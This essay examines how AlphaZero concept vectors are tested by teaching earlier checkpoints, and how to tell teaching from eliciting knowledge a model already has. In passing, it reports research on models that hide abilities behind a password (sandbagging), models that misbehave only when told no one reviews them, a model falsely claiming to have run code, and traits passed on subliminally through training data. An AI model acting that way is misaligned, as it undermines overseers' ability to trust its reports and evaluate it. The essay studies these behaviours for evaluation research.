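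Schut's thesis adds the condition that, in positions used to find concepts, the disagreement had to lead to a different evaluation by the stronger version. This should remove some choices between equal moves, although Schut doesn't say how large the difference in evaluation had to be. Two equally good moves can also pass the rule for inferior lines if a large difference in visits is enough by itself, because the search visits a move more often when the network's policy favours it.

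To estimate how common arbitrary disagreements are, we could compare two checkpoints of equal strength, for instance from separate training runs, and count the positions where they choose different moves. If they disagree about as often as the two versions in the study, a disagreement by itself is weak evidence of late learning. We could also look at several checkpoints between step 512,000 and the end of training, because a new preference that appears and persists is better evidence of learning than one that switches back and forth.

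Even if a disagreement reflects real learning, the vector found there may represent an old concept. The earlier checkpoint helps to choose the position, but the formula for the vector only compares lines from the final version's search. Suppose both networks represent king safety, but the final one has learned to give it less weight in closed positions. They may then choose different moves, and the resulting vector may represent king safety itself, even though AlphaZero's late learning was only about when to apply it.

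To find out whether the concept itself was learned late, we'd have to look for it in the earlier checkpoint. A concept's direction can change during training, so the same vector may not work there. Instead, we could use the vector and the final network's activations to label positions, then train a probe to predict those labels from the earlier network's activations, as Ge and colleagues did with crosscoder features. If the probe succeeded, the information was already in the network at step 512,000, whether or not the network used it to choose moves.

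## How does teaching an earlier checkpoint test a concept?

A vector that explains AlphaZero's choice in one position may represent an idea that applies to many positions, or it may fit only that position. Schut and colleagues used teaching to tell which is true. If the vector represents a real concept, other positions that fit it should have something in common, and a weaker network that studies some of them should get better at the rest.

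The test has four steps:

1. Find prototypes, which are positions that strongly express the concept.
2. Find a student, an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that plays these positions differently from the final version.
3. Teach the student with some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the others.

The student receives positions and AlphaZero's move probabilities for them, but not the concept vector or any explanation in words. The vector is used only to select the positions.

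### Finding the prototypes

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues choose prototypes for static concepts, which appear in a single position, by scoring each position and keeping the top 2.5%. The score is the position's activations multiplied by the concept vector. This gives 750 prototypes from their 30,000 positions, however many of those contain the concept. If only ten did, almost all the prototypes would be positions without it.

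The new concepts were all dynamic, so the researchers needed a rule based on AlphaZero's search to identify prototypes. They applied the condition that had produced the vector to other positions. A position is a prototype if, at every step, the line AlphaZero chooses scores at least as high on the concept as an inferior line.

A meaningless vector should satisfy each of these comparisons about half the time. If the comparisons were independent, it would satisfy all five in a five-step line in about 3% of positions, and all ten in a ten-step line in about 0.1%. The real figures are probably higher, because consecutive positions resemble each other. So some prototypes will fit the vector by luck, especially when the lines are short.

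Because the published formulas have no margin, a position can satisfy them even when the concept is completely absent. A sparse vector may use only a few activations, and if those are all zero in both lines, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true. Requiring the chosen line to score higher by some minimum amount would exclude these positions.

The researchers then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.

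### Finding a student that fails

The student has to play reasonable chess without already playing the concept's positions as AlphaZero does. To measure this, Schut and colleagues use top-1 agreement, the share of positions in which the student and the teaching model give their highest probability to the same move:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max \pi_s(x_i) = \arg\max \pi_t(x_i)\big]$$

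Here π<sub>s</sub> and π<sub>t</sub> are the move probabilities from the student's and the teaching model's networks, without search. The sum counts the positions where their most probable moves match. The student is the latest checkpoint with an agreement below 0.2.

Suppose the checkpoints had these scores on one concept:

| Training step | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
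| Top-1 agreement | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The student would be the checkpoint from step 16,000. The checkpoint from step 8,000 also fails, but it has learned less chess, so it would have less to build on.

The cut-off of 0.2 is arbitrary. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a student that guessed at random would agree with AlphaZero about 3% of the time. A student that agrees 19% of the time falls below the cut-off but may already handle some of the prototypes for the right reason.

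A student fails when it chooses other moves, but it may still have the concept somewhere in its activations. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) points out that a network need not use the information it represents.

The rule for picking the student also introduces a small bias. The published formula measures agreement on the test prototypes, the same positions later used to measure the student's improvement, so it tends to pick a checkpoint that happens to do badly on them. For example, a checkpoint that would agree with AlphaZero on 23% of all the concept's prototypes might agree on only 18% of the test prototypes. Almost any further training would change some of its answers, and its score could rise towards 23% even if it had learned nothing about the concept. A control lesson should produce a similar rise, so comparing the two lessons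 mostly removes this bias.

### The lesson

During the lesson, the student learns to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on the training prototypes. The training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_t, \pi_s) = \sum_a \pi_t(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_t(a)}{\pi_s(a)}$$

The sum runs over the possible moves *a*. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it is large when the student gives a low probability to a move that AlphaZero strongly favours. Here is how it might change in a position with three sensible moves:

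| | Move A | Move B | Move C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Student before the lesson | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.03 |
| Student partway through | 35% | 40% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Student after the lesson | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.09 |

Most of the improvement happens in the first part of the lesson, but the student's first choice is still move B at that point, so its top-1 agreement hasn't changed. A student can therefore learn a good deal about a concept without raising its top-1 agreement. Reporting the KL divergence on the test prototypes as well would show this partial progress.

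As written, the formulas train and grade the student on one move per prototype. But a dynamic concept is supposed to motivate a whole plan. A student might learn that AlphaZero tends to retreat its queen in a certain kind of position without learning how to continue. We could check this by letting the student play on for several moves and comparing its line with AlphaZero's.

The number of training epochs, or passes through the training prototypes, is unclear. The preprint's main text gives 50, while its appendix gives 5, with a learning rate of 0.0001. The main text of the published version mentions only the 50. The two figures may describe different experiments, but anyone repeating the study would have to choose between them.

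### The control lesson

AlphaZero's final version is much stronger than the student, so the student would probably improve by copying its moves in any set of positions. To separate this general improvement from learning the concept, the researchers trained another copy of the student, as a control, on positions chosen at random from AlphaZero's games. They didn't use human games because AlphaZero's are higher quality and closer to what the student saw in training.

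They tested both copies on the concept's unseen prototypes and on random positions, which makes four combinations of lesson and test. These invented scores show how to read them:

| Test positions | Before any lesson | After the concept lesson | After the control lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen prototypes | 15% | 45% | 22% |
| Random positions | 30% | 38% | 34% |

We can define teachability as the gain from the concept lesson minus the gain from the control lesson:

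$$\text{Teachability} = (A_{\text{concept}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{before}})$$

On the unseen prototypes, this is (45 − 15) − (22 − 15), or 23 percentage points. The starting score cancels out, so it doesn't affect teachability. We need it only to show that the student did badly before the lesson. The preprint's appendix also has a score that subtracts the result of a control lesson.

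The second row matters because a concept lesson might just be a better chess lesson overall. In the example, it also beats the control lesson by 4 points on random positions. Subtracting this general advantage leaves 19 points that seem specific to the concept. If the concept lesson had raised the score on random positions to 57%, its advantage there would also have been 23 points, and nothing specific to the concept would remain.

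In the real experiment, Schut and colleagues found that students who had studied a concept's prototypes did better than the control students on both kinds of test. We'd normally expect the control students to do better on random positions, because their lesson's examples came from the same source as that test. The prototypes must therefore have been better teaching material in general, perhaps because AlphaZero's plans in them were clearer. The published article has graphs of all four combinations of lesson and test for several concepts, but its main text doesn't state how much of the gain remained after accounting for this general advantage.

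The descriptions of the control also differ. The preprint's main text describes random positions from AlphaZero's games, while its appendix describes a random vector. The published version's methods section also describes random positions, but its introduction says "a random v would lead to no improvement", where *v* is the concept vector.

Selecting prototypes with a random vector is a stricter control than picking positions at random. A random vector can select prototypes in the same way as a real one, so the positions in the control lesson would also have something in common. This control can therefore test whether any consistent selection of positions would have worked as well, which random positions can't. The results section also reports that students improved after the random lesson, only much less, so the claim of "no improvement" must refer to some other comparison or be an exaggeration.

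A third option would be a lesson on a different concept. If a student learns about open files and improves just as much on positions about knights, the lesson probably taught it nothing specific to open files.

### What happened with AlphaZero

In the published graphs, the student is the checkpoint from step 16,000, and the concepts come from layer 19 and from layer 23, which is in the part of the network that chooses moves. For these concepts, the students learned faster from the prototypes than from random positions and improved on positions outside the lesson. This is good evidence that the prototypes for each of these concepts had something useful in common, because a vector that fits only the position it came from should not produce this result, except by luck.

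The students also learned quickly. After 50 epochs on a small set of prototypes, they matched AlphaZero's moves as often as a checkpoint with 10,000 to 100,000 more iterations of self-play, according to the preprint. The range in the published version is 10,000 to 250,000.

Comparing the student with later checkpoints makes the lesson look more impressive than it is, because the student could copy good moves from a finished program, while the network has to discover them in self-play. The comparison also covers only one concept's test positions, so a student that matches a much later checkpoint on those positions may be far weaker than that checkpoint in the rest of the game.

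According to both versions of the study, the researchers chose the latest checkpoint with agreement below 0.2 as the student, which removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. If each of the 3,974 positions from the previous stage had produced one candidate, about 95 would have remained.

It isn't clear how choosing a student can remove a concept, because some checkpoint should almost always qualify. A network near the start of training picks moves almost at random, so it should agree with AlphaZero far less than 20% of the time on nearly any set of positions.

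One explanation is that the researchers considered only checkpoints that could already play chess, and dropped a concept if all of them did too well on its prototypes. In that case, AlphaZero had learned most of the candidates early, or their prototypes were ordinary positions with obvious moves. Another explanation is that the 97.6% also includes concepts the student failed to learn. Then many of the candidates may have been vectors that fit a single position and didn't help the student with others.

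If the first explanation is right, the search for concept vectors mostly found things that weren't new to the student, whereas if the second is right, it mostly found things that weren't concepts. The published version repeats the figure but doesn't establish which explanation is correct, and its main text doesn't specify how much a student had to improve for a concept to pass.

The pass mark matters because there are so many candidates. If nearly all 3,974 were worthless and each had a 1% chance of passing by luck, about 40 would pass, a large share of the 95 survivors. The simplest safeguard would be to retest the survivors with new prototypes and a new control lesson, since a lucky candidate would be unlikely to pass twice.

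### How to read each outcome

| Before the lesson | After the lesson | What we can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The student succeeds | No lesson needed | The student and the teaching model share the knowledge needed for these positions. |
| The student fails | It improves clearly more than after a control lesson | The student wasn't using the concept before, and the prototypes can teach it something that carries over to new positions. |
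| The student fails | It improves about as much as after a control lesson | The student got better at chess in general. There is no evidence that it learned this concept. |
| The student fails | It still fails | Undecided. |

The second row is a pass. We would usually say that the student lacked the concept before the lesson, but this assumes that the lesson didn't just bring out a concept the student already had.

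The last row is undecided because a lesson can fail for many reasons. The vector may not represent a concept, there may have been too few prototypes, or the student may have lacked a simpler idea that the concept depends on. A failed lesson is a good enough reason to drop a candidate when there are thousands of others, but it is weak evidence that AlphaZero doesn't have the concept.

The first row can also be misleading. If a checkpoint from halfway through training already succeeds, the concept isn't unique to the final version, but it may still be unknown to every human player.

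### What a pass shows

Schut and colleagues use the test mainly to check whether a concept is useful. They write in their abstract that the filters for teachability and novelty ensure that the concepts are "useful and meaningful", and in a thesis, Schut discusses teachability under "Finding Meaningful Concepts" and novelty in a separate section. This use of the test makes sense because their definition requires a concept to help with a task.

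The test measures agreement with AlphaZero, which is an imperfect measure of how well the student plays. When two moves are equally good, AlphaZero's preference between them may be arbitrary, and a student that learns this preference will score higher without becoming stronger. We could measure usefulness more directly by having the taught student play against a copy that had the control lesson, starting each game from an unseen prototype. If the concept is useful, the taught student should win more often.

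The concepts that help AlphaZero may also differ from those that help people. Lovering and colleagues warn of this in their study of Hex, where the program put little weight on some ideas that a human player might value. In chess, an idea might instead help only a player that can calculate as far ahead as AlphaZero.

One limitation acknowledged in the preprint is that teaching an AI system may differ from teaching a human. The student checkpoint has the same architecture as its teacher and receives an exact probability for every move. A grandmaster has neither advantage, so a concept that a checkpoint learns easily may be very hard for a person. The opposite is also possible, because a grandmaster has a great deal of chess knowledge that a checkpoint from step 16,000 lacks.

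The result also doesn't show that the student learned the concept the vector represents. The positions selected using the vector may have something else in common, and the student could have learned that instead. To check, we could train a probe for the concept on the student's activations before and after the lesson. If the probe did no better afterwards, we'd have reason to suspect that the student had learned something else.

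A pass also doesn't show that AlphaZero learned the concept late. The researchers looked for concepts in positions where the final network disagreed with the checkpoint from step 512,000. But the student in the published graphs is the checkpoint from step 16,000, and self-play brought AlphaZero to the taught student's level within another 250,000 iterations, by about step 266,000. That is long before step 512,000, so the student may have been taught mostly things that the step-512,000 checkpoint and the final network had both already learned. The positions that the student still got wrong could be the ones that require what AlphaZero learned at the end of training.

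The checkpoint from step 512,000 would be a better student for testing late learning. The researchers could take prototypes only from positions where it and the final network prefer different moves. Its agreement on these would be zero, which meets the requirement of being below 0.2. If a concept lesson then helped it on unseen positions more than a control lesson did, the gain would be much more likely to come from something AlphaZero learned late. The control would be essential because agreement that starts at zero can only stay the same or rise.

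Even that result would not show that people lack the concept, because it is evidence about only one student. If AlphaZero developed here as it did in the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the student from step 16,000 gave little weight to king safety. A good lesson on king safety would then probably have passed the test, although chess teachers have taught the idea for generations.

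## Did the student learn the concept, or did it already have it?

A lesson can improve a student by giving it something it lacked (teaching) or by bringing out something it already had but wasn't using (elicitation).

We can use a student to tell when AlphaZero learned a concept only if we know whether the student learned it from the lesson or already had it. If the checkpoint from step 16,000 already had the concept and the lesson only brought it out, then AlphaZero learned it before step 16,000, and the checkpoint's poor score before the lesson was misleading.

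### Why a low starting score can't settle it

A model can be trained to fail a test of an ability it has. In *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Without the password, their test scores look like those of a model that never had the abilities. *The Elicitation Game* compares ways of bringing out abilities hidden like this, and on a coding task only fine-tuning worked.

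Models can also fail this way by accident. According to *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, some language models count small numbers of items correctly internally, and a probe can read the count from their final layer. But the matrix that turns activations into digits barely responds to this information, so the models give wrong answers. A small correction to the matrix raised accuracy by up to 80%.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, show how much of a model's knowledge a starting score can miss. They tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the catalogue numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, the model's most likely answer was right for only 22 terms. They also sampled 50 answers for each term and said the model had latent knowledge of the term if at least one answer was correct.

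They then trained the model on all 800 pairs. On average, the model needed 2.9 passes through the data to learn a pair it had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 passes to learn one it didn't. Part of this gap could be because the latent facts were more common in medical writing, but latent knowledge was still the strongest predictor of learning speed after the researchers adjusted for that.

Testing the student on unseen examples doesn't solve the problem either. In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on the catalogue numbers of 400 gene-function terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. It gave the right number for 5.8% of these at some point during training, and did so more often for terms it had latent knowledge of. Catalogue numbers are close to arbitrary, so training on 400 of them can teach the model very little about the rest. Most of these gains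 probably came from knowledge the model already had.

### Can we just let the student try more often?

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can produce within a realistic budget, such as a limited number of attempts. They call it elicitation when training makes a behaviour the model could already produce within that budget more likely, and creation when training enables the model to produce a behaviour within the budget that it previously could not.

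If a model has a probability *p* of giving the right answer on each try, its chance of giving it at least once in *N* independent tries is:

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 5% in 10 tries and 99% in 1,000. The same lesson could therefore count as creation under a small budget and as elicitation under a large one. Li and Liu accept that what counts as reachable depends on the budget, among other things, so they want claims about capabilities to explain how a gain came about, not just report it.

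Repeated sampling works well for catalogue numbers because a lucky guess is unlikely. The medical catalogue has 18,961 entries, so even a model that guessed randomly among real catalogue numbers would find the right one in 50 tries only about 0.3% of the time. In chess, a student that picked randomly among 30 legal moves would find AlphaZero's move in 50 tries about 82% of the time.

For a chess student, the probability it gives to AlphaZero's move is a better measure than top-1 agreement. A student that gives that move 30% and another move 35% fails on top-1 agreement, but it clearly treats AlphaZero's move as a strong candidate. A probability of 1% is less informative, because the student could still have the concept in its activations without using it, as the language models did with counting.

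### Counting the bits in a lesson

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure, in bits, how much information the student needs from the lesson.

They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the student and train them in exactly the same way. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. Alice sends the first answer in a code based on the student's current predictions, so an answer that the student gives a probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. An answer with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 takes five. Both then train their copies on that answer, and Alice uses the updated predictions to encode the next one.

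The total cost includes bits that the student never learns to save, because some answers remain hard to predict after training. Excess description length, or EDL, subtracts these:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here ℓ(θ<sub>i−1</sub>; *x*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) is the student's loss on example *i* just before it learns from that example. *L*<sub>test</sub>(θ\*) is the fully trained student's average loss on new examples, and *n* is the number of training examples. The student can train on the examples several times, but the sum includes only the losses from the first pass.

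Suppose two chess students each have eight positions to learn from, and the correct answer is AlphaZero's move. These are their invented losses, in bits:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | New positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Both students start out roughly guessing among 32 moves, and both end up giving AlphaZero's move a probability of about one half, so tests before and after the lesson wouldn't distinguish them. But Ana's EDL is 12 − 8 = 4 bits, and Ben's is 26 − 8 = 18 bits. Ben needed much more information from the lesson, so Ana is more likely to have had the concept already.

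We can also see how EDL changes with the length of the lesson:

| Positions in the lesson | Ana's EDL | Ana's EDL per position | Ben's EDL | Ben's EDL per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 18 | 2.25 |

Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily in elicitation, as Ana's does. In teaching, it may rise at first, as Ben's does. One reason is that a concept may have several parts, and the later examples complete the set. If a concept has five equally common parts and each example shows one at random, a student needs about 11 examples on average to see them all. EDL per example eventually falls in teaching too, because the student runs out of things to learn. An experiment that started with a long lesson could therefore miss the rise.

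### What EDL measures and what it leaves out

EDL is zero or positive on average, provided that training doesn't make the student worse on new examples. If the answers are random, EDL should be about zero, because a student that can't predict them needs five bits to encode each answer, whether in the lesson or new, however long it trains. Random answers are therefore a useful check that an experiment measures learning rather than effort.

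EDL resembles an older measure, surplus description length, which compares the student with the lowest loss any student of its kind could reach. Researchers usually don't know that lowest loss, so EDL uses the loss the student actually reaches. The two measures agree when training gets the student close to the lowest possible loss.

The choice of test examples also matters. If a concept saves one bit at each position where it applies, but applies to only 2% of positions, it saves an average of 0.02 bits per position on a random test set. A student could learn the concept perfectly with barely any change in its EDL, so for a concept test we should measure the final loss on unseen prototypes.

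EDL also depends on the training method, so we can compare two students only if they train in the same way. For language models, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer in the output. Otherwise, a student that learns to write "The answer is" before each number would seem to have learned a lot of arithmetic.

They also warn against assuming that one yes-or-no answer can teach at most one bit. Suppose a student considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a question. If the answer is "yes", the student learns which rule is right, which removes 10 bits of uncertainty.

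This is correct, but such answers are rare. The student gave "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, so Alice would also need 10 bits to send it. Averaged over the answers the student expects, a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit about the rule, and this average is called mutual information. The paper is wrong to suggest that it can be as large as the uncertainty about the rule even when there is little uncertainty about the answer.

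Elicitation may only require showing a student which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all reasonable replies. If the student can already add, one example is enough to show it which kind of reply the questioner wants.

But a student that learns from one example may not have already had the concept. If the right move in every prototype is to retreat the queen, a student could quickly learn to do this without having had the idea behind it. A low EDL can mean that the student already had the concept or that the lesson was easy. Donoway and colleagues accept that EDL measures how much predictions improve and doesn't show how the student makes them.

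### What happened with language models

*Bits That Count*, the companion paper with the experiments, reports that elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach much of its best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

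Donoway and colleagues report experiments on TinyStories-1B and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. With more data, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero.

The most convincing experiment changed what a model knew beforehand. After the researchers taught it a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols, the information it needed to learn the task fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and what had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation. This is better evidence than a comparison of different tasks, because the researchers knew they had added the relevant knowledge. But a student may need little information because it knows something related, so needing little doesn't prove that it already had the exact concept.

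Loss can also improve without much change in ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on worked solutions from a stronger model. Just 29 solutions brought out substantial reasoning ability in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models improved little or got worse, even though their loss on new examples fell. EDL is calculated from loss, so we should report it alongside a task score.

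### Training only a small part of the model

Another way to limit a lesson is to let it change only a few of the student's weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Donoway and others, reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between an original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, a tiny part of a language model.

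Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this idea to look for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual situations. They gave each model examples of a behaviour, usually for 100 training steps, and let training change only a random fraction *p* of the available parameters. For the larger models, these parameters belonged to an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. They then compared the result with training all the available parameters:

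$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training all}}$$

One of the models was Gemma3-27b-it, which tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters on examples of distress, Gemma expressed it about as much as after full training. For two control behaviours, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, they had to train at least 25% of the parameters to match full training.

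The exact threshold is uncertain. According to the paper, Gemma needed 15% to 25% of the parameters in a comparison that used the same examples of distress for Gemma and two other models. The other two, which don't normally express distress, still fell short of their fully trained level at 25%.

A test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave a similar result. An earlier search had found prompts that make this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

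Kane and colleagues also built five pairs of models so that they knew which model in each pair had a hidden behaviour. That model misbehaved only when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies, and the other never did. The researchers couldn't tell the two models in a pair apart with any of ten prompting tricks, but they could by training 5% of the parameters. The method worked poorly for laziness, where a model completes only part of a task. When they trained only 5% of the parameters, even the model with this hidden habit had trouble learning to show it broadly, so slow learning doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. The researchers haven't established how often the method gives wrong answers.

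The bigger problem for our question is that this method measures tendencies rather than knowledge. Gemma can already write Greek, so training it to answer in Greek doesn't teach it the language. It needed more parameters for this than for distress because it doesn't normally answer English questions in Greek. Similarly, a chess student could have a concept but need a long lesson before it tended to use it in certain positions. A lesson that works with few parameters is some evidence of elicitation, but one that needs many is only weak evidence of teaching.

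### Does unlearning make an ignorant student?

It would be easier to tell whether a student learned the concept if we knew that it lacked the concept beforehand. Machine unlearning tries to produce such a student by training a model to lose selected knowledge. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, did this so that people could practise teaching a novice.

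The experiment used the language model Mistral-7B and 2,074 multiple-choice questions about the programming language Python. The original model got about 85% of the test questions right. After unlearning, it got about 75% right at the mildest setting and less than 50% at the two strongest. Training on the forgotten questions restored part of the loss, and lessons from another language model acting as a coach generally worked better. Neither method fully restored the model's original accuracy.

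Song and colleagues describe the student's starting state as genuinely limited knowledge, but their method makes this doubtful. They replaced each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones and trained the model towards those. A model trained this way may still know the right answer but have learned to prefer wrong ones. In one example, the student showed a mistaken belief rather than a gap in knowledge when it said that a Python command for linking two errors was a security feature for hiding them. The lesson may therefore have undone the earlier training instead of teaching the student Python.

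To find out, we'd need a control model that never saw the relevant material, and Song and colleagues didn't have one. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines unlearning as successful when the unlearned model behaves like such a control, retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. But unlearned models tended to recover forgotten content even when fine-tuned on separate, harmless data.

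Probes also suggest that unlearning can leave much of the knowledge behind. In one set of results from *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers recognized only 0% to 10% of the images in a category they were supposed to have forgotten, while linear probes on the same networks got 36% to 78% right. Some of that accuracy may not come from leftover knowledge, because a network that had never seen a particular breed of dog might still represent fur and ears well enough for a probe to learn the breed. The probe therefore also needs a control network that was never taught the category.

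*UNO* (2025) makes this comparison for image generators by briefly retraining both unlearned models and control models that were never trained on the forgotten images. On photographs of celebrities, every unlearned model recovered more than the control, which suggests that it retained some of the knowledge. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less. Unlearning seems to have made these models harder to retrain, so they appeared to have less knowledge of the digits than a model that was never trained on them.

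An early checkpoint is therefore a better novice than an unlearned model. The checkpoint may have a concept that it doesn't use, but nobody has trained it to give wrong answers.

### How to add these measures to the chess test

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have combined any of these measures with a test that teaches a concept to an earlier checkpoint. The control lesson that Schut and colleagues used doesn't show whether the concept lesson taught the concept or elicited it.

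The results are ambiguous. The students learned quickly, as we'd expect from elicitation, but imitating a strong player may also be a fast way to learn something new. On the other hand, the step-16,000 student comes well before step 32,000, when many human chess concepts became readable in the probes of McGrath and colleagues. If the new concepts developed similarly, the student probably lacked most of them, or at least didn't have them in a form that a simple probe could read.

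EDL would be easy to add because the lesson already calculates the KL divergence between AlphaZero's move probabilities and the student's. The researchers would only have to record it for each prototype before the student first trains on it:

$$\text{EDL} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{KL}_i - n\,\overline{\text{KL}}_{\text{test}}$$

The last term uses the trained student's average divergence on unseen prototypes. AlphaZero's uncertainty about the best move adds to the loss on both sets of prototypes, but roughly cancels because the researchers split the prototypes at random. They should also repeat the lesson with the prototypes in different orders, since the order affects the result.

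A single EDL figure would be hard to interpret, so it would be best to give the same lesson to several checkpoints. Suppose the lesson took 300 bits at step 4,000, 280 at step 8,000 and 40 at step 16,000, and all three students ended up with about the same loss. The low figure at step 16,000 can't be due only to the concept being simple, because then all three figures would be low. AlphaZero must have learned something between steps 8,000 and 16,000 that made the lesson easier, although this could be a simpler idea that the concept depends on.

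The researchers could use the same checkpoints for limited-parameter training, in which the lesson changes only 5% of a student's weights. They would then compare the result with full training and with lessons on other concepts. Those concepts should be about equally hard to learn, because otherwise the comparison would mostly measure differences in difficulty.

Before relying on either measure, we could test it on two students whose histories we know. We'd teach the concept to one of two copies of the step-16,000 checkpoint, then train that copy to give its original answers on the concept's positions again, much as Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability. Both copies would fail the starting test, but only one would have learned the concept. If the lesson then takes the same number of bits for both copies, either the retraining erased the concept or EDL can't detect it,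 and a probe could help us tell which.

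## What else can make a student improve or fail?

A student that lacked the concept can still pass the test for the wrong reason. An early AlphaZero checkpoint shares its starting weights and early training with the network that teaches it, and research on language models suggests that such a student can learn things that the lesson's examples don't contain. A student can also fail a good lesson, for example because it lacks a simpler idea that the concept depends on.

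### Learning a preference from numbers

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this effect subliminal learning. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model from OpenAI, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the instruction, or from models told to love other animals, had no such effect.

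The experiment closest to a concept test used handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues gave a small image classifier extra outputs that were not used when training it on digits. A student learned to match only those extra outputs, on random inputs without digits, and still became good at recognizing digits. So imitation can pass on a skill as well as a preference. This worked only if the student had the same starting weights as the teacher or already behaved like it.

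### Why shared weights could cause this

Suppose the teaching model and the student both start with weights θ<sub>0</sub>, and training moves the teaching model's weights by a small amount Δ. On any example, its outputs change by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output depends on each weight. To imitate the teaching model, the student has to change its own outputs by *J*Δ. If it learns by reducing the squared error, one training step moves its weights by η*J*<sup>⊤</sup>*J*Δ, where η is the learning rate. We can compare the two movements by multiplying them:

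$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result is never negative, so the student never moves against the teaching model's direction, whatever the example is about. If the teaching model moved in the direction that most improved it at some task, a small enough step will normally improve the student at that task too.

Suppose there are two weights and one output. The teaching model moves by (2, 1), and the output rises with the first weight and falls with the second, so *J* = (1, −1). The output changes by 2 − 1 = 1, which pushes the student in the direction (1, −1). The student's second weight moves the opposite way from the teaching model's, but the movement as a whole still agrees with the teaching model's because their dot product, 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, is positive.

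A student with different starting weights has a different *J*. If its *J* is (−1, −1), the same change in output pushes its weights towards (−1, −1), and the product is −3. The student then moves away from the teaching model in weight space while learning to match that model's output.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but only for a single small training step. A real lesson has many steps, so the theorem explains why hidden transfer can happen but doesn't guarantee that it will.

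### Is a shared starting point necessary?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) argues that a teacher model's preference for owls affects which numbers it chooses through accidental connections in its weights. On this account, a student trained on those numbers can pick up the preference only if its weights have the same accidental connections.

To test whether accidental connections matter, they added random noise to the weights of two language models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy copy of each model as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the preference had passed through meaningful connections, we'd expect noise to weaken the transfer. This is good evidence that accidental connections help, but it can't show that a shared starting point is necessary,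 because the teacher and student always shared one.

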